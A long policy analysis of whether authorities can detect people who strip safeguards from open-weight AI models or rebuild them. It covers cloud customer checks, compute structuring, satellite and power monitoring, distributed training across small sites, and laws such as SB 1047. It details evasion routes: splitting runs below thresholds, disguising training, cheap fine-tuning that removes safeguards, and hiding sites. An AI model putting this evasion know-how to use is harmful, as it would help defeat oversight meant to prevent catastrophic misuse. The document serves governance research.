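Cloud companies have better evidence, and for much smaller runs. They charge by the chip-hour, and *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) points out that they can convert chip-hours into total operations. It proposes that they check the identity of customers above a threshold and report high-risk ones to the government, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. Cloud companies can often recognise training without seeing a customer's code or data. *Detecting Hidden ML Training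 With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* reports 98.2 percent accuracy at identifying it from the chips' activity readings.

Training a copy of Qwen3-8B from scratch would take about 1.2 million H100-hours at 40 percent of peak speed. The long fine-tuning attack on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* took about 10 H100-hours. A cloud company would certainly notice a customer training the Qwen copy, but the fine-tuning attack would look like ordinary use, such as a student renting one chip for an afternoon.

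These records exist, but governments mostly do not receive them. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that American cloud companies have no binding duty to verify their customers or share the information with the government. Executive Order 14110 had called for them to identify foreign customers who trained highly capable models. The Remote Access Security Act could bring back some of this by extending export controls to chips used over the internet. The House of Representatives has passed a version, according to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, and Congress was still debating the bill in May 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) explains that if the bill became law and the Commerce Department wrote rules under it, cloud companies would have to check that buyers and users were either unrestricted or licensed. The bill is mainly a response to Chinese companies renting chips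 they cannot buy, and it would do little about American customers who face no export restrictions.

About 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe, so Erben and colleagues suggest that the EU could encourage developers to obtain cloud records voluntarily as proof of compliance. These records are less useful when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, and they don't exist for a developer that owns its chips.

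### Splitting a run into smaller ones

A customer can also break up a large job so that no single piece reaches the reporting threshold. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting a large bank transfer to avoid a report. The customer might train the model for a while with one cloud company, save the weights and continue with another. The customer could instead use several accounts to train copies of the model at the same time and exchange updates between them, or disguise the training as something else, such as a weather simulation.

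Seferis and Fist propose that cloud companies look for this in two steps. The companies would first compare each job with limits on total operations, operations per second and the bandwidth between machines. A job above all three limits counts as training, and a job above any one counts as possible training. The limit on total operations has to be well below the legal threshold, because each job is only a fragment of a larger run. For a legal threshold of 10²⁶, they suggest a limit of 10²⁴. Disguising a job doesn't help much at this step, since a customer can add fake activity but can't remove the computing that training requires.

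The companies would then add up each customer's suspicious jobs, combining those that ran one after another and parallel jobs that exchanged a lot of data. They would flag the customer for inspection if the combined total or speed was too high. This requires cloud companies to share records with each other or with a regulator. It also requires identity checks good enough to connect accounts under different names.

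Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is probably feasible. They base this on what cloud companies can already measure and did not test the method on real jobs. They name one clear exception, training in which the separate parts exchange almost no data. The next section covers how close developers have come to that.

The method is also designed for frontier models and is much less practical for smaller ones. Seferis and Fist want the speed limit low enough that a training run that stays under it takes at least three years. For a 10²⁶ FLOP run, that is about 10¹⁸ operations a second, or 1,000 H100s at full speed. Someone could then rent 500 H100s and train a copy of Qwen3-8B in about 100 days without going over either limit.

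To catch that customer, an authority would have to design the system around 10²⁴ FLOP. The same three-year rule then gives a speed limit of about 10 H100s. Seferis and Fist accept a high false-alarm rate because so few companies can afford frontier training, and they assume fewer than ten cloud companies can host it. Neither assumption holds for customers who rent ten chips.

They also say that their method would not detect tampering, because removing a safeguard from an open model takes too little compute. Ideally, they would like removal to take about as much compute as training the model. They argue that tampering matters mainly for future models. If dangerous abilities appear only in models that take 100 times as much compute as today's, starting from a current open model saves almost none of that compute. This argument may already be out of date for hacking, given GLM-5.3's attacks on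 Firefox.

### Looking for the hardware

Someone who trains on privately owned chips leaves no cloud records, so an authority has to find the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how well it could do this at sites of different sizes. They judged that tracking new chips and watching known ones would remain workable even for small amounts of hardware, but that finding hidden sites would fail first.

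Tracking new chips is feasible because few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. But no international registry of AI chips exists yet, and a new one would have to start with millions of chips already in use.

Using public information, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China and the rest to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for, about a thousand times as many as training a copy of Evo 2 requires. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house only 15 percent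 of the chips, far fewer than it has traced to an owner, though it looked only for large sites.

The most recognisable part of a data centre from above is its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look odd beside a building of only about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the kind of chiller found on hospitals and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

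Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that searches satellite images for data centres. In tests it recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. The sample was very small, and they caution that their 10,000-chip figure rests on this one analysis. Intelligence agencies may do better. Scher and colleagues similarly describe sites with 10,000 chips as probably quite easy to find and those with 1,000 as uncertain.

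Electricity records also become less useful for finding smaller data centres. Data centres draw power steadily day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. Only 335 to 1,325 data centres in the world draw more than 10 megawatts, according to one estimate, so an authority could check them all, along with the cryptocurrency mines and factories that have similar patterns. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, the amount that 100 H100s need, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much. Utilities already keep these records, but an authority needs their cooperation to see them, whereas it can use satellite images without anyone's permission.

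The table converts each size of site into the largest model it could train in 90 days at 40 percent of peak speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Can satellites find it? | Training in 90 days (FLOP) | Largest model from the previous section within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No | 3 × 10²³ | Evo 2, 7B version |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Probably not | 3 × 10²⁴ | Evo 2, 40B version |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Usually, if not hidden | 3 × 10²⁵ | DeepSeek-R1 |
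| 100,000 | 100 MW | Yes, and hard to hide | 3 × 10²⁶ | Llama 3.1 405B |

Physical monitoring is therefore reliable for runs above about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but a patient developer can complete a larger run undetected than the table suggests by training for longer. A developer could also hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owner works to conceal them.

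The visible range also covers less each year as algorithms improve. If they keep improving threefold a year, a run that needs 10,000 chips today would need only 1,000 in about two years, and its site could be mistaken for a supermarket.

### Six layers of verification

If governments agreed on limits, they could combine several kinds of evidence to detect violations. The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification that could each provide separate evidence.

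Three of the monitoring methods use equipment. Security features inside AI chips could log their activity. Devices on the network cables could intercept the data that chips exchange and compare it with what the owner has declared. Sensors could measure power use to confirm that the declared work accounts for all the computing at the site, and a trusted cluster could rerun parts of that work to check that the results match. Built-in chip features could eventually reveal the most, but governments might have to replace chips with poor security. Governments could add some versions of the other devices to existing hardware.

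The remaining layers depend on people. Governments could protect and reward whistleblowers, interview staff, and use their intelligence agencies. These methods need no new technology and could start soon. How well they work depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are.

Baker and colleagues think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance on its own. But they say many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them, and that people will probably be able to circumvent the equipment until research advances a good deal. They also worry about misuse, because a system that inspects everyone's AI work could leak trade secrets or concentrate power.

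The six layers are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for three months come to about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the system is designed for runs somewhat larger than the one that produced DeepSeek-R1. Baker and colleagues chose this scope to avoid intruding on smaller work. It also means that the human layers, which are closest to ready, are much better suited to catching rebuilding than tampering. A large training run involves engineers, suppliers and electricians, any of whom might talk, whereas one person can fine-tune a model alone.

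### When would tampering become visible?

Suppose a developer used 10²⁵ FLOP to pretrain an open model, and an attacker wants to remove its safeguard. The treaty by Scher and colleagues bans fine-tuning above 10²³ FLOP, so the attack would have to use this share of pretraining before it reached the ban:

10²³ ÷ 10²⁵ = 1%

The duty to report starts at 10²² FLOP, or 0.1 percent of the original model's training compute. The table applies the shares measured in small models to this larger model and shows how much resistance would have to increase to reach each limit. The last column uses the European Commission's guidelines, under which someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute.

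| Measured share of pretraining | Increase needed for the treaty's reporting duty (0.1%) | Increase needed for the treaty's ban (1%) | Increase needed for the EU's one-third rule (33%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005% (filtering, 1B language model) | 200-fold | 2,000-fold | 67,000-fold |
| 0.010% (filtering and suppression, 1B language model) | 10-fold | 100-fold | 3,300-fold |
| 0.055% (filtering, 6.9B language model) | 1.8-fold | 18-fold | 610-fold |
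| 0.42% (filtering, 3B protein model) | None | 2.4-fold | 79-fold |

The EU rule is clearly irrelevant to tampering, because it exists to decide when a company has changed a model so much that it should be responsible for the result. The treaty's limits look closer to being reached, and the best result already exceeds the reporting threshold. But this assumes that the shares hold for a much larger model, which nobody has tested. In absolute terms, the most expensive attack in the table used 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 1/400 of the reporting threshold and 1/4,000 of the threshold for the ban.

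A fixed compute limit also equals a very different share of pretraining for models of different sizes. Removing a safeguard from Qwen3-8B would reach the ban if it took 5.8 percent of the compute used in pretraining, but for Llama 3.1 405B the figure is only about a quarter of 1 percent. Even repeating all of the small protein model's pretraining would not trigger the duty to report, so an attacker could rebuild that model as freely as tamper with it.

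An authority could lower the limit instead of waiting for better safeguards. To cover the attacks in the table, it would have to set the limit at around 10¹⁹ FLOP or lower, and one H100 can perform 10¹⁹ FLOP in about seven hours. The authority would then be monitoring almost everyone who fine-tunes a model, including students and small businesses, and it still could not find an attacker who owned a single suitable chip.

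Breaking the limit would not expose the attacker either. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions about speed, 16 H100s can perform 10²³ FLOP in 73 days, and the treaty allows anyone to keep that many without registering them. In two years, an attacker could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10 percent of pretraining for the model in this example. Such an attacker would have to use hardware that the authority was watching only if resistance rose above that level, which is at least 24 times the highest measured share. Renting the computing for an attack of that size would cost between $1.2 million and $5.6 million, and the same amount of computing could train a model like Trinity Large from scratch.

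## Can distributed training hide a rebuild?

Someone with several million dollars and about two years could probably rebuild a mid-sized open model on hardware spread over a handful of small sites, each below every proposed cluster threshold. There is little reason to do this today, because a single site with 1,000 H100s would probably escape notice. But if monitoring became stricter, the option of spreading out the hardware would limit how much it could add to the cost of a rebuild. Distributed training works far less well for frontier models, which would need hundreds or thousands of sites and would be much weaker than the amount of compute used suggests.

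### Why the chips normally sit together

Developers train a large model by running many copies of it at once. Each copy processes different text and calculates how every weight should change. The copies then exchange and average these proposed changes, called gradients, so they all start the next step with the same weights. A gradient contains one number for each weight, and a long training run has hundreds of thousands of steps.

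An ordinary internet connection is far too slow for training a large model across distant sites. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. At 32 bits per parameter and 60 megabits a second, one exchange would take about eight days, and the 235,000 exchanges in the full run would take about 5,000 years. Connections inside a data centre carry 400 gigabits a second or more, several thousand times as much. Developers therefore keep their chips close together, which makes large training runs visible to satellites and easy to define in law.

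### Exchanging less, and less often

One solution is local SGD, a method in which each copy takes a set number of training steps by itself before the copies average their weights. With 100 steps between exchanges, they send a hundredth as much data as they would by exchanging after every step.

DiLoCo, a 2023 method whose name is short for "distributed low-communication", improves on the averaging. Each site works out how far its weights have moved since the last exchange:

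site's update = weights at the last exchange − weights now

The sites average their updates, and a second optimiser applies the average to the shared weights. This optimiser carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds, which produced much better models than plain averaging. In the original experiments, the sites could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small performance loss.

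Streaming DiLoCo, which followed in 2025, sends one part of the model at a time while training continues, so the sites need less network capacity at any moment and spend less time waiting. But they still had to keep pace with one another, and one broken site could hold up the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction. A central program combines updates from whichever groups of chips are ready and gives more weight to those that have processed more text. In a simulation of 1.2 million unreliable chips, eight such groups spent 88 percent of their time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for ordinary training. The groups can also use different kinds of chips.

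The sites can also compress what they send. SparseLoCo, a descendant of DiLoCo, divides each large update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each block. Each of these takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, whereas an uncompressed update uses 32 bits for every number:

(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146

Each site keeps a record of what it left out of each update and adds most of it to later ones. If the sites also exchange updates only once every 30 steps, they send about 4,400 times less data than in ordinary training. That roughly makes up for the difference between a data-centre connection and a 100-megabit home connection.

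### What developers have trained this way

The largest published run of this kind produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that they trained it over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using roughly 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and participants earned rewards through a cryptocurrency network. At least 70 participants contributed at some point, with about 17 in an average round. Each round consisted of 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were busy about 94.5 percent of the time. For INTELLECT-1, an earlier model with 10 billion parameters, the figure was 82 percent.

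Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 65.6 percent after training on nearly twice as many tokens. On two tests of common sense, Covenant-72B was about four points behind. This is a good result, but Llama 2 dates from 2023, and better training data may have made up for some of the performance lost by distributing the training. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for such differences.

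Douillard and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training the same models with both distributed and ordinary training. In their longest test, a model with 5 billion parameters averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks with distributed training and 70.1 with ordinary. That run took about 3 × 10²² FLOP, a sixteenth of the compute used for Covenant-72B.

Later projects have used less compute. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, describes a model with 100 billion parameters, but the developers stopped training after two days and 1.1 billion tokens. The run used about 6.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 1/700 of Covenant-72B's total. It tested a way to split the model so that each participant needed only one chip. Each Covenant participant had to hold the whole model, which required a server that rents for about $50 an hour. Orion's system trained at about 65 percent of the speed of chips in one place.

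BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported plans to train a much larger model on the network that had hosted Covenant-72B. By August 2026, the network had produced Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, which has 10 billion parameters.

Covenant-72B was fairly close in size to the rebuilds that matter here. Its network processed about 200 million tokens in each 21-minute round, so the main run would have taken around 80 days. A copy of Evo 2 needs 4.6 times as much compute, which would have taken the same network about a year. The run was not hidden, though, and every participant would have had to register under the treaty by Scher and colleagues, because each server counts as roughly 18 H100-equivalents, just over the treaty's limit of 16.

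### What would a hidden run cost?

Rahman built a simulator to estimate how much a developer would have to spend to train a model while keeping every site under that limit. In the simulation, the developer is well funded, the sites have 100-megabit internet connections, and an authority is searching for them. Rahman considers only pretraining, since fine-tuning is easier to distribute.

The run can last up to 740 days. This limit comes from a formula for the longest run worth doing:

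longest run in years = 1 ÷ (hardware growth + software growth + spending growth)

There is a limit to how long a training run is worth making, because a developer who needs more time would do better to start later, with better chips and methods and more money. This limit, calculated from logarithmic growth rates, is about four and a half months at today's rates. Rahman assumes that a treaty would slow annual growth to 6 percent for hardware, 50 percent for software and 3 percent for spending, which would extend the limit to about two years. A treaty that slows AI progress would therefore also give a secret project more time.

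The simulator then applies two discounts to the computing that the sites perform:

value of the run = operations × efficiency × balance

Efficiency accounts for the losses from spreading the work out. Exchanging updates infrequently lowers it by 2 to 10 percent, because the copies drift apart, and compressing the updates lowers it by about 1 percent. The biggest loss usually comes from averaging many copies that have learned from different text. Two copies may each be improving, yet their average may be worse than either. Averaging leaves between 15 and 90 percent of the compute's value, and larger models lose less. If the developer splits a model across several sites, compressing the data that passes between its layers lowers efficiency further.

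Balance is the size of the model relative to its training data. A small site has little memory and can hold only a small model, so a developer with a lot of compute must train that model on far more text than is ideal, and each extra token helps less. The simulator therefore works out how much ordinary training at one site, with a well-chosen model size, would produce an equally good model.

| Target, after the efficiency discount | Cost of hardware | Number of sites | Equivalent ordinary training (FLOP) |
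|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (draft treaty's ban) | $1.6 million | 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3, 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $6.3 million | 7 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU threshold) | $31 million | 34 | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $441 million | 625 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (California's threshold) | $3.8 billion | About 4,700 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

In the last row, the chips perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations. Inefficiency discounts their value to 10²⁶, and the poor balance discounts it again to 2.1 × 10²⁵, about the compute OpenAI is estimated to have used for GPT-4. Moving from the 10²⁵ target to the 10²⁶ target multiplies the cost of hardware by 124 but the value of the run by only 3.3. These figures don't support Rahman's conclusion that distributed training could produce models as capable as those at the current frontier.

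They are more worrying for mid-sized models. Evo 2, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1 each took between 1.7 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, close to the second row, where the balance discount is only about 4 percent. Hardware for a run of that size costs around $6 million. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer hardly needs distributed training, since a single site at the treaty's limit could do the work in about two years.

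The balance discount can also exaggerate the loss for someone copying a small model. Companies often train small models on extra data because they are cheaper to run than large ones. Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B on about 4,500 tokens per parameter, more than 200 times the usual ideal of about 20, so the simulator would apply the discount even to Alibaba's own training run. Rahman accepts that the discount is too harsh on models trained on moderately more data than the ideal. But a small model loses more when many sites average their updates.

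These prices also depend on how long the developer is willing to train. Rahman argues that a developer could still pass the thresholds in six months, but the cheapest hardware for 10²⁵ FLOP barely reaches that total in two years, so finishing in six months would take at least four times as much hardware. If rebuilding gets 4.2 times cheaper each year, as in the earlier estimate, a developer who waited two years could do the same training for about an eighteenth of the price, so a slow, hidden run makes sense mainly if progress has slowed.

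### How far the estimates go beyond experiments

The main efficiency factors come from experiments on models with up to 16 billion parameters and up to 16 copies. Rahman extends them 10- to 300-fold in model size and up to 250-fold in the number of copies. The estimates in the first two rows of the table are fairly reliable, because those runs need only a few sites and use at most about seven times the compute of Covenant-72B. The run in the last row uses about 200 times the compute of Covenant-72B and relies on splitting each model between sites, which developers have barely tested at scale. Under more pessimistic assumptions about that method, a run on 2,000 sites would be only about half as efficient.

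A rougher estimate by Epoch AI gives similar losses. Going from one site to eight has about the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If the trend continued, the factor would be about 2 at 34 sites and 6 at 10,000. Rahman's figures imply slightly larger losses, with factors of 1.7 at seven sites and 2.7 at 34.

Rahman says most of the extrapolations are cautious, and one assumption has already proved too cautious. The simulator originally assumed 16-fold compression, but Covenant-72B's developers then achieved 146-fold with very little loss. Other assumptions favour the evader. The largest runs would need tens of trillions of tokens of good, unrepeated text, more than anyone has collected from the open web. The simulator also assumes every site finishes its work on time. The formula for balance could be wrong in either direction, because the research behind it covered runs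 only up to about 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

### Can an authority find the sites?

Rahman uses judgement rather than test results to rate six countermeasures by how well they would work against private groups and against governments, and by how much they would burden everyone else.

| Countermeasure | Against non-state evaders | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
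| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory threshold | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |

Rahman recommends all but the first two. Slowing every internet connection from 100 to 10 megabits a second would raise an evader's cost for the 10²⁵ run from $31 million to $2.8 billion. But the average American connection already downloads at 310 megabits a second, so the authority would have to slow almost everybody's. Watching traffic is unpromising because most of it is encrypted and a training site needs no more capacity than many homes have.

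Tracking chips targets the number of chips an evader needs, which distributed training can't reduce. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) points out that the technique lets an organisation pool chips but doesn't give it any more of them. Because distributed training is inefficient, an evader needs more chips than an ordinary developer does. To check a chip's location, a server would send it a coded challenge and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. If many chips stopped answering, the authority would know that something was wrong.

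Existing chips lack this feature, however, and many cannot get it through an update. Even a registry that covered 99 percent of the world's 20 million frontier AI chips would miss 200,000, and the 10²⁵ run needs fewer than 600 H100-equivalents. A registry would therefore do more to stop someone from secretly buying new chips than from using old, unrecorded ones. Newer training methods can also mix old and new chips, which makes the unrecorded ones more useful.

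Whistleblowers become more likely as the number of sites grows, because more people have to buy, install and repair the equipment. Rahman proposes copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties and protects them from retaliation. A bill that the Senate has passed would do the same for violations of chip export rules, but not for illegal training runs.

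A simple illustration shows why the number of sites matters. Suppose each site has an independent 1 percent chance of exposing the whole operation (an invented figure):

chance of staying hidden = 0.99ⁿ, where n is the number of sites

A run on seven sites would have a 93 percent chance of staying hidden, a run on 34 sites a 71 percent chance, and a run on 625 sites about a 0.2 percent chance. The risk of being exposed by the people involved is therefore serious for someone building a frontier model but small for someone copying Evo 2.

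Financial investigators have the same difficulty with small runs. Rahman considers purchases worth millions to billions of dollars easy to detect when private companies in market economies make them. This is convincing for $441 million of hardware but less so for $6 million, which a university or an ordinary technology company might spend on chips without attracting attention.

Inspections work best once investigators have a suspect, because one site may contain evidence of the others. Rahman compares these inspections to those the United States and Russia conducted of each other's nuclear facilities, but those countries knew where the main facilities were. Inspectors would also need to visit several sites at once, because the newest training methods can continue without some of their sites.

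Governments are harder to catch than private groups. A government can protect its project from informants and keep its purchases out of financial records that foreigners can see. A foreign whistleblower programme has trouble reaching people inside the project. Rahman therefore thinks no single method would defeat a determined state, and relies on combining the methods with ordinary intelligence work.

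### The memory threshold

The treaty's cluster threshold covers only computing speed. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site that stays under the limit can still hold a fairly large model. Rahman proposes also requiring owners to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This would cut the largest model that one unregistered site can hold from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion. Most research workstations and single servers have far less than 1,280 gigabytes, so few ordinary users would have to register.

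MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a summary of the research, says the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training frontier-scale models, but the paper that followed in May puts the increase at about 50 percent for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The second figure is probably better because it is later and more specific. Both say the evader would need about five times as many sites. In the illustration above, going from 34 sites to 170 cuts the chance of staying hidden from 71 to 18 percent, so the extra sites may matter more than the extra money.

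But the change would not affect the smallest runs. The hardware in Rahman's estimate for 10²⁴ FLOP already meets the proposed memory limit, so the cost would stay at $1.6 million. The hardware in the estimate for 10²⁶ FLOP also meets the limit, so that cost would not change either.

MIRI has added the threshold to its draft treaty and considers it highly unlikely that an evader could keep such an operation secret. But MIRI is assuming a network with tens of thousands of sites and a treaty under which governments have already located most of the world's chips. Its judgement is therefore little evidence about whether a rebuild that uses seven sites could be hidden.

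### Who could replace a safeguarded model this way?

Almost nobody would need to hide a rebuild today, because existing safeguards are so cheap to remove. Spreading one across several sites to avoid detection would be attractive only if removing the safeguard cost millions of dollars and an authority monitored fairly small clusters.

In that situation, distributed training would limit what monitoring could achieve. Rahman estimates that reaching 10²⁵ FLOP this way costs about three times as much as doing it at one site. If the same ratio applied to a $10 million rebuild, an attacker could avoid monitoring for about $30 million, and heavier penalties for ordinary clusters would not raise the price further. With costs falling 4.2-fold a year, a threefold increase would delay the rebuild by about nine months. To gain more time, the authority would also have to make distributed training riskier,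 through chip tracking and informants.

A terrorist group short of engineers would find distributed training even harder than an ordinary rebuild, because an unreliable network is harder to run than one cluster. A company has the engineers, and the evader Rahman has in mind is a well-funded developer. But a company that wants to sell or publish its model has to explain where the model came from. A state could also use distributed training, although it could often hide a single cluster of the necessary size instead.

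A replacement would most likely come from a public network of volunteers or paid contributors. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) uses "decentralised" only for community projects with no central coordinator, not for training that one organisation coordinates across its own sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. Decentralised projects usually publish their weights, as the developers of Covenant-72B did, so a single run could give everyone an alternative to the safeguarded model. Kryś and colleagues think this would matter most if the companies that now release open weights stopped doing so.

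Epoch AI doubts that such decentralised networks will gather enough hardware to reach the frontier this decade. Their training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, but were still about 1,000 times smaller than frontier runs at the end of 2025. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. That is no longer enough for a frontier run, but it is about nine times the compute used to train Evo 2. At 20-fold annual growth, decentralised runs would reach the size of DeepSeek-R1's around the end of 2026, but no published run has come close to that size.

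Kryś and colleagues also expect large companies to stay ahead, partly because they can adopt any useful method that smaller projects invent. They think export controls on chips will remain relevant, since low-communication training changes how developers use compute but not how much they need. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 survey, is more pessimistic and warns that large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade if distributed training continues to scale. It also cites Mueller's argument that AI compute is simply distributed computing, and that governing it would require unrealistic control over computers in general. That goes too far for frontier models, which still need enormous numbers of chips, but the concern is reasonable for mid-sized ones.

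Rahman is more worried than Epoch AI mainly because Rahman considers a rich developer who can buy the necessary hardware, while Epoch AI considers a community project that has to persuade thousands of owners to contribute theirs. Neither the developer nor the project has to reach the frontier to replace an open model that is already a year or two old.

Public networks are easy to find because they advertise for participants, but deciding whom to regulate is harder. Covenant-72B still depended on a central program that determined which updates were accepted and on a company, Cloudflare, that stored them, so an authority could have put pressure on Cloudflare or whoever ran the program. Kryś and colleagues warn that a network with no central components might be impossible to shut down, although nobody had built a fully decentralised one by mid-2025.

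## Do any laws or proposals join the two measures?

No law in force clearly requires both durable safeguards on published weights and monitoring of the hardware someone could use to train a replacement. California's SB 1047 came closest, with duties for developers and for companies that rent out computing power, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The EU's rules address both measures only lightly. Most other rules either exempt published weights or don't mention them, and some relax their protections once an equivalent open model exists.

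### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill applied to "covered models", meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost above $100 million. Anyone who trained such a model counted as its developer and had duties before training, before release and every year afterwards.

These duties extended to what other people might do to the model. AGORA's archived copy of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) defines a "post-training modification" to include fine-tuning and "removing safeguards against hazardous misuse or misbehavior of the model". Before training began, the developer had to write a safety protocol describing how its tests would assess the risks of such modifications. The protocol also had to address the possibility of someone using the model to "create another covered model"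 capable of critical harm, which seems to include distillation. Critical harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

The bill required a developer to take reasonable care to install "appropriate safeguards" against critical harm before releasing a model, and prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained. It did not mention tamper-resistant weights, but a developer that wanted to publish a dangerous model's weights could hardly have relied on refusals that strangers can remove for a few dollars. It would have had to use a more durable safeguard, keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model, or keep the weights private.

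The bill made some allowance for open release. Its shutdown requirement covered only the copies of a model that the developer controlled, so developers did not have to recall published weights. However, they had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours, and these included the failure of "controls limiting the ability to modify a covered model." A successful attack on a tamper-resistant model would probably have qualified.

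The duties on computing companies applied when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. An analysis for the California Assembly calls them "know your customer" requirements, like those proposed for cloud companies elsewhere. The company had to record the customer's identity, business purpose and means of payment, and assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. It had to keep records of its checks for seven years, show them to the attorney general on request, and be able to shut down the customer's work.

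Together, the two sets of duties would have covered people who sought a dangerous model either by altering an open one or by training their own. If someone had rented a cluster to train an equivalent of a safeguarded open model, the cloud company would have known who the customer was, and the customer would have become a developer with the same duty to install safeguards.

The developer's duties would have provided most of the protection, though. At the prices used earlier, 10²⁶ FLOP costs at least $120 million. The most compute anyone has measured for removing a safeguard is 0.42 percent of pretraining, which would cost between $0.5 million and $2.4 million. An attacker would therefore have removed the safeguard without the checks on cloud customers detecting it.

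### Gaps in the bill

SB 1047 would have covered almost none of the rebuilds priced earlier, because they need far less than 10²⁶ FLOP. It required nothing of a cluster's owner unless there was a customer, so a company with its own chips would not have had to report them. It also counted machines as one cluster only if they were linked by a data-centre network of more than 100 gigabits a second, so small sites training together over the internet would not have qualified.

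The penalties were uneven too. For a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, a developer could owe up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, which would be $10 million if the compute cost $100 million. A cloud company that failed to check a customer could owe up to $50,000.

Someone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new model. If the fine-tuning used less compute but still cost more than $10 million, the result was a "covered model derivative", for which the original developer kept some responsibility. Read literally, the definition of a derivative oddly excluded a copy that someone had uncensored with $200 of fine-tuning, although it included copies altered without fine-tuning, whatever the cost.

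This was probably a drafting error. The developer would still have had duties concerning the original model, including for harm it "materially enabled", so a court might have applied those duties to harm from the cheap copies.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected partly because it selected models by cost and size, when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The protein and DNA models discussed earlier are good examples. But lowering the threshold to cover them would have applied the bill to many more developers, and the open-source community already opposed it.

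### The laws in force

California passed the narrower SB 53 a year later. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and explain how they manage catastrophic risks, but the framework's section on protecting weights applies to "unreleased" ones. Developers must also report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. SB 53 kept SB 1047's plan for a public computing cluster but dropped its duties on private clusters. A developer can therefore publish the weights of a covered model without showing that its safeguards survive fine-tuning, provided it follows its own framework and makes the required disclosures.

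New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups them with SB 53 as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Those duties do not apply to cloud companies or chip owners. In New York, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have 72 hours to report a critical incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

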